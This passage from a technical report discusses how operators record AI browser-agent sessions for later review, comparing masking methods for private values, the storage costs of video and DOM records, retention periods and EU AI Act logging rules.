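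For video, Kernel instead suggests that the customer stop the recording, perform the sensitive steps in live view, and then start a new recording. This reliably keeps a card number out of the video, but it also leaves out everything else that happened during those steps.

Suppose the first recording in the printer shop ends at the payment page with a total of €204, and the second begins 40 seconds later with a total of €233. The reviewer can see that the total rose by €29, the price of the warranty, but can't tell whether the agent ticked the box, the shop added the warranty automatically, or a person took over in live view and chose it.

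Pausing the recording hides the agent's actions as well as the values that a field mask would hide. The operator can reduce this loss by pausing only the video and continuing to save a masked action log and DOM record, which would still show, for example, a click on a warranty box. As with any recording, the operator's program, not the agent, should control the pause.

### Keeping private values checkable

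Datadog offers restricted viewing. Englehardt and colleagues' images of FullStory recordings show a striped overlay where text is missing. An operator would probably have to build most of the other compromises, and nobody has tested how well reviewers work with them.

The operator could encrypt each private value, such as an address, and store it separately. The replay would show a reference number in its place, and someone outside the review team would hold the decryption key. A reviewer could follow the whole purchase and ask for the address only if it mattered. The recorder can encrypt with a public key, which can't decrypt the values, so someone who breaks into the recorder later can't read old ones. But the private data still exists, and if the decryption key is lost, that data can't be used as evidence.

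A keyed hash lets a reviewer check a value without reading it. The recorder combines the value *v* with a secret key *k* to produce a short code, H(k, v). Later, a checking program calculates the code for the card the agent was supposed to use:

H(k, v typed) = H(k, v expected)

If the codes match, the agent almost certainly typed the right number, but if they differ, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent used another card or mistyped one digit. Even an extra space would change the code, so the recorder should put values in a standard form before computing it.

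A hash without a key would be unsafe for card numbers. If a thief knows the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number, there are a million ways to fill in the rest. The check digit reduces these to 100,000, which a computer can try almost instantly. With a keyed hash, the thief would also need the key or access to the checking program, so the operator should limit how many comparisons anyone can make with that program.

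The best way to calculate the code is to read the field's value from outside the page and do the calculation there. PostHog and Sentry let customers supply a masking function, but it runs in the page, where a hostile site might read the key. The operator's program could instead calculate the code from the text it sends to the browser, but the field may end up containing something different. For example, AWS's typing command skips accented letters.

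The operator can avoid giving the agent passwords and card numbers. The agent types a token, such as SHOP_CARD, and the operator's program replaces it with the real number just before sending it to the page. The action log then names the credential without revealing it, so a reviewer can check which credential the agent chose, which field it went into and which site received it. The program should fill in the number only on the shop's own site, because a convincing copy of the shop could otherwise collect it. The page may still display the real number, so screenshots and DOM records need masking too. Tokens can't protect information that the operator doesn't know in advance, such as a message in someone's mailbox.

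Restricted viewing keeps the most evidence available for review. Most reviewers would work from a masked copy, and a few could open the original when the masked copy didn't settle a question. The operator should log each time someone opens the original. Restricted viewing protects private data least of all the options if an attacker gains access to an authorised reviewer's account.

Whichever method the operator uses, the record should mark each omission. A blank field could mean that the agent typed nothing, that the recorder failed or that a rule hid the text. With Sentry's "ignore" setting, a replay shows that an input changed but doesn't show the text, so a reviewer could easily think the field was empty. A useful marker would give the field's name, the time, the masking rule and whether the field contained anything. For a break in a video, it would give the start and end times, the reason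 and who stopped the recording.

| Method | What a reviewer can still check | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encrypted value | Everything, once the key holder agrees | The private data still exists, and someone can lose or steal the key |
| Keyed hash | Whether the value matches an expected one | A mismatch doesn't show what the agent typed |
| Credential token | Which credential the agent used, and where | The page may display the real value |
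| Restricted viewing | Everything, for authorised reviewers | A stolen account can expose everything |
| Omission marker alone | That something is missing, when and why | The value or action is lost |

An operator can use different methods for different fields in the same session. For the printer purchase, the quantity, price and warranty box can stay readable, because they reveal little and a reviewer needs them. The operator could encrypt the delivery address and store a keyed hash of it, so that a program can compare the address with the instruction. A token and a keyed hash would be enough for the card number, and UserReplay's old practice of leaving the last four digits visible would help a person recognise the card. The reviewer doesn't need the security code, so the recorder can save only a marker that the field was filled.

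## What each record costs to store and keep

Once an operator has settled what to mask, it still has to pay for recording the rest and decide when to delete it. The two kinds of record are expensive at different points:

| Cost | Pixel record | Structured record |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the browser | Producing and sending images | Watching for page changes and writing them out |
| Encoding | Heavy, if the operator wants video | Ordinary file compression |
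| Storage | Grows with picture size, quality and motion | Grows with pages opened and changes made |
| Retrieval | A few short pieces of video | A snapshot and every change up to the chosen moment |
| Review | Someone watches, or a model reads images | Someone watches a replay, or a model reads text |

Browserbase replaced its rrweb recordings even though they were cheaper to store and needed no video encoding.

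### Load on the browser

The web edition of Sentry's *Replay Performance Overhead* reports a 2023 test on one of Sentry's most complex pages, a large data table. Recording the page's DOM raised total blocking time, a measure of how long the page was too busy to respond, from 2,663 to 3,037 milliseconds, or 14%. On simple settings pages the increase was about 100 milliseconds. *Benchmarking the impact of session recording on performance* (Pregasen, 2022), published by PostHog, describes a test of PostHog's own recorder on three business websites. Pregasen concluded that the recorder had no discernible effect, but he measured memory and network traffic, not blocking time.

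Screenshots also take processing power. Sentry's phone recorder takes at most one screenshot per second. In Sentry's tests, it raised processor use from 4% to 13% on iOS and from 36% to 42% on a Pixel 2 XL running Android. These figures are not enough to tell which method would slow an agent's browser more, because the tests used different devices and measures.

By default, Sentry's web recorder adds a warning to the replay when 750 nodes change at once and ends the replay at 10,000 to protect the page.

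### Why a still screen takes little space

A video encoder such as H.264 stores some frames whole and, for the frames in between, only what differs from neighbouring frames. Parts of the screen that stay the same therefore add almost nothing, and when an agent types one letter into a form, the encoder saves only a tiny patch.

According to the mobile edition of Sentry's *Replay Performance Overhead*, turning five screenshots into one video segment made them nearly five times smaller. The saving would be about that large if the first screenshot took up nearly all the space in the segment. But some of it may come from lower picture quality, since Sentry encodes at only 75 kilobits per second, or 16.9 MB for 30 minutes. Sentry's measured network use, which includes some debugging data, was 10 KB per second on iOS and 7 KB on Android, or 18 MB and 12.6 MB for 30 minutes. These figures are for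 phone screens at reduced resolution, so a legible desktop video would need more space.

A DOM recording starts with a snapshot of the whole page. In Pregasen's test, this snapshot was 269,358 bytes, about 96 times the 2,799-byte average of ten later updates. Those updates ranged from 457 to 12,772 bytes, depending on how much of the page had changed.

Page changes compress well together because they repeat the same node numbers, attribute names and style names. In Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay’s delivery layer to be lighter on your page* (2026), compressing events in batches instead of separately made the data from 20 sessions of one application 22.4% to 36.5% smaller.

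A player needs every event since the last full snapshot, so a recorder can't drop events arbitrarily. When a page closes, browsers typically let a script send at most 64 KB of remaining data. If more is waiting, Amplitude keeps the oldest events and drops the newest. This hardly matters when the session is a shop visitor's, but in an agent's session the dropped events could include the shop's response to "Place order".

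### Thirty minutes on two pages (invented example)

Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes on a long form that changes 240 times. In a second session, it spends 30 minutes on a page of live share prices, with 120 shares and five figures for each, all of which update every second. These formulas estimate the size of each record:

Periodic images = (T ÷ i) × p

Video = (T ÷ g) × w + n × d

Snapshot plus changes = a × s + c × m

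*T* is the session's length in seconds. For images, *i* is the interval between them and *p* is the size of each image. For video, *g* is the interval between whole frames, *w* is the size of a whole frame, and *n* and *d* are the number and size of the frames that store only differences. For the DOM record, *a* and *s* are the number and size of full snapshots, and *c* and *m* are the number and size of the changes.

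| Value | Form | Live prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | One every 5 s, 200 KB each | The same | Assumed |
| Whole video frames | One every 10 s, 100 KB each | The same | Assumed |
| Difference frames | 240 of 3 KB | 1,800 of 15 KB | Assumed |
| Full snapshots | One of 269 KB | One of 269 KB | Size from Pregasen, number assumed |
| Later changes | 240 of 2.8 KB | 1,080,000 of 50 bytes | 2.8 KB from Pregasen, the rest assumed |

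The results are:

| Record | Form | Live prices |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic images | 72 MB | 72 MB |
| Video | 18.7 MB | 45 MB |
| Snapshot plus changes | 0.9 MB | 54.3 MB |

The video is about 20 times the size of the structured record for the form, but the structured record is about 20% larger than the video for the live prices. The structured record becomes larger than the video when its changes average more than (45,000 − 269) ÷ 1,800 ≈ 25 KB per second, or about 500 changes per second here. With a video at Sentry's 75 kilobits per second, the threshold would be about 185 changes per second.

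The larger DOM file also records changes that the video misses, such as price changes in rows far below the visible part of the page. If a price changes five times between two video frames, the DOM recorder can log all five values.

A DOM record can also grow larger than video when pages have no live feed, because each new page needs a new snapshot. If each page load adds 269 KB to the DOM record and one 100 KB frame to the video, the form session's two files would reach the same size at about 106 pages, or one page load every 17 seconds. An agent comparing hundreds of products might load that many pages.

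These sizes leave out the pictures and fonts that a reliable replay needs. Sentry's test page downloaded about 8 MB, so storing everything a browser receives could make the form's record nine times larger. But many sessions on one site will share the same files, and the operator needs only one copy of each.

*Additional information*, from New Relic, another monitoring company, suggests a rough average of 5.3 MB per DOM replay, which falls between the two examples. At its sample price of $0.40 per GB, a million form sessions would cost about $380 and a million live-price sessions about $21,700. New Relic's own example comes to $106 because it records only 5% of a million sessions, but sampling is poorly suited to agent runs.

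### Encoding only what someone watches

Browserbase reports that customers replay only about 8% of sessions. It was encoding every session when it announced its new recorder, but the design also lets it encode roughly the first 30 seconds in advance and the rest on demand. If the advance part is *h* seconds and the share of sessions watched is *q*, the average amount of video to encode per session is

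E = h + q × (T − h)

For a 30-minute session, this is 30 + 0.08 × 1,770 ≈ 172 seconds, or 9.5% of the full length, assuming that pressing play triggers encoding of the whole session. The saving is smaller for short sessions, since a one-minute session would still need 32 seconds on average. The viewer may also have to wait briefly after jumping to a part that nobody has watched.

Encoding video only on demand saves processing, but the operator has to keep the original images, their timestamps and a note of which tab each came from, which can take much more space than the finished video. With one 200 KB image per change, the form session would need 48 MB of images instead of 18.7 MB of video, and the live-prices session 360 MB instead of 45 MB. An operator who plans to keep a video for a year should encode it before deleting the images.

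The 8% figure describes customers who look at recordings mostly when something has gone wrong. If an operator has a model check every run, the share rises to 100% and the saving disappears, unless the model reads the stored images directly, which requires no video encoding.

DOM replay needs no video encoding, but jumping to a late moment can require loading much of the recording, whereas a video player can fetch one ten-second segment. The number of files also affects the cost, and PostHog writes sessions to storage in batches to reduce that number.

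### How long hosts keep recordings

Browserbase records every session by default and stores the recording for 31 days. Cloudflare records a session only if recording is turned on, for two hours at most, and deletes the recording 30 days after the session ends. The default matters much more than the extra day of storage, because if an agent buys the wrong printer in a Cloudflare session and nobody had turned on recording, there is no replay to check.

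The two-hour limit is a choice and is not inherent to DOM recordings. New Relic stores up to four hours of a session, according to its *Introduction to session replay*. AWS customers store the recordings themselves and decide when to delete them.

Customers of Browserbase and Cloudflare can download their own copies of recordings, but should check that each download worked. Cloudflare may briefly report a recording as missing while it is still finishing the file, and a program that doesn't try again would have no copy when the recording expires a month later.

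### The EU's six-month minimum

For some uses of AI, European law requires records to be kept for longer than a month. The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in employment decisions, education, credit, insurance and law enforcement. According to *Article 12*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

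The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the matching rule for providers, the companies that supply the system.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation left the three articles on logs unchanged. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

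An agent that opens job applications in a browser and ranks the candidates could well count as high-risk, because it takes part in an employment decision, while an agent that buys a printer is unlikely to. According to the law firm Cooley, some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task are exempt, so an agent that only files the applications might not count as high-risk.

Even for a high-risk agent, it isn't clear that the law covers the whole session record. Article 12 refers to "events (logs)" and doesn't mention screenshots or video. An action log that the agent's software writes automatically fits that description well, but a video made by a separate hosting company fits it less well and might not be under the deployer's control. The cautious course is to keep a complete event log for at least six months rather than rely on a recording that disappears after 30 days.

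### Keeping some evidence longer

With tiered retention, the operator deletes the bulky parts of a record early and keeps the rest for longer. According to PostHog's *Session replay architecture*, the company already keeps page addresses and counts of clicks and key presses in a database, apart from the bulkier recordings, and stores recordings in different places depending on how long each customer keeps them.

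Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a month like the one on the form. Keeping every video for a year takes 10,000 × 18.7 MB × 12, or about 2.2 TB after the first year. Keeping videos for one month, and 2.5 MB of logs and selected images per session for a year, takes 187 GB + 300 GB = 487 GB, about 78% less.

Deleting the largest recordings first can save more space than deleting by record type. The form's entire DOM recording takes 0.9 MB, less than five screenshots, so deleting it early would save little space. The live-price recording takes 54.3 MB and would be the first candidate for deletion. Privacy may still be a reason to delete a small file.

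An operator can shorten a video record by keeping only the few ten-second segments around a purchase. To allow the same for a DOM recording, the recorder should take a full snapshot just before the agent pays for or deletes anything.

The main weakness of tiering is that the operator has to choose the evidence before anyone has asked the question. For the printer purchase, suppose the operator keeps the action log, the event targets, the server's replies to basket and order requests, and images from just before and after each action:

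| Question after six months | Answer from what remains |
|---|---|
| Which button did the agent click to order? | The event target identifies it |
| What did the shop charge? | The server's reply may give the total |
| Which price had the agent received? | Unknown, unless the operator also kept the request to the model |
| Could the agent have refused the warranty? | Unknown, because the panel opened and closed between actions |
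| Did the shop show the delivery charge before the order? | Yes, if a kept image shows it; otherwise unknown |

The last question is the hardest to plan for, because showing that the charge never appeared requires a continuous record, while a single image is enough to show that it did. The operator would face the same problem if a better checking program became available next year, since it could check old sessions only through the records the operator had chosen to keep.

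The operator can avoid some of this loss by suspending deletion for any session that involves a complaint, a refund or a disagreement between records. Keeping a random sample of ordinary sessions as well gives reviewers complete runs to compare these with. The problem sessions can be saved only if someone notices the problem while the video still exists, so keeping video for 30 days is too short if the operator checks card statements once a quarter.
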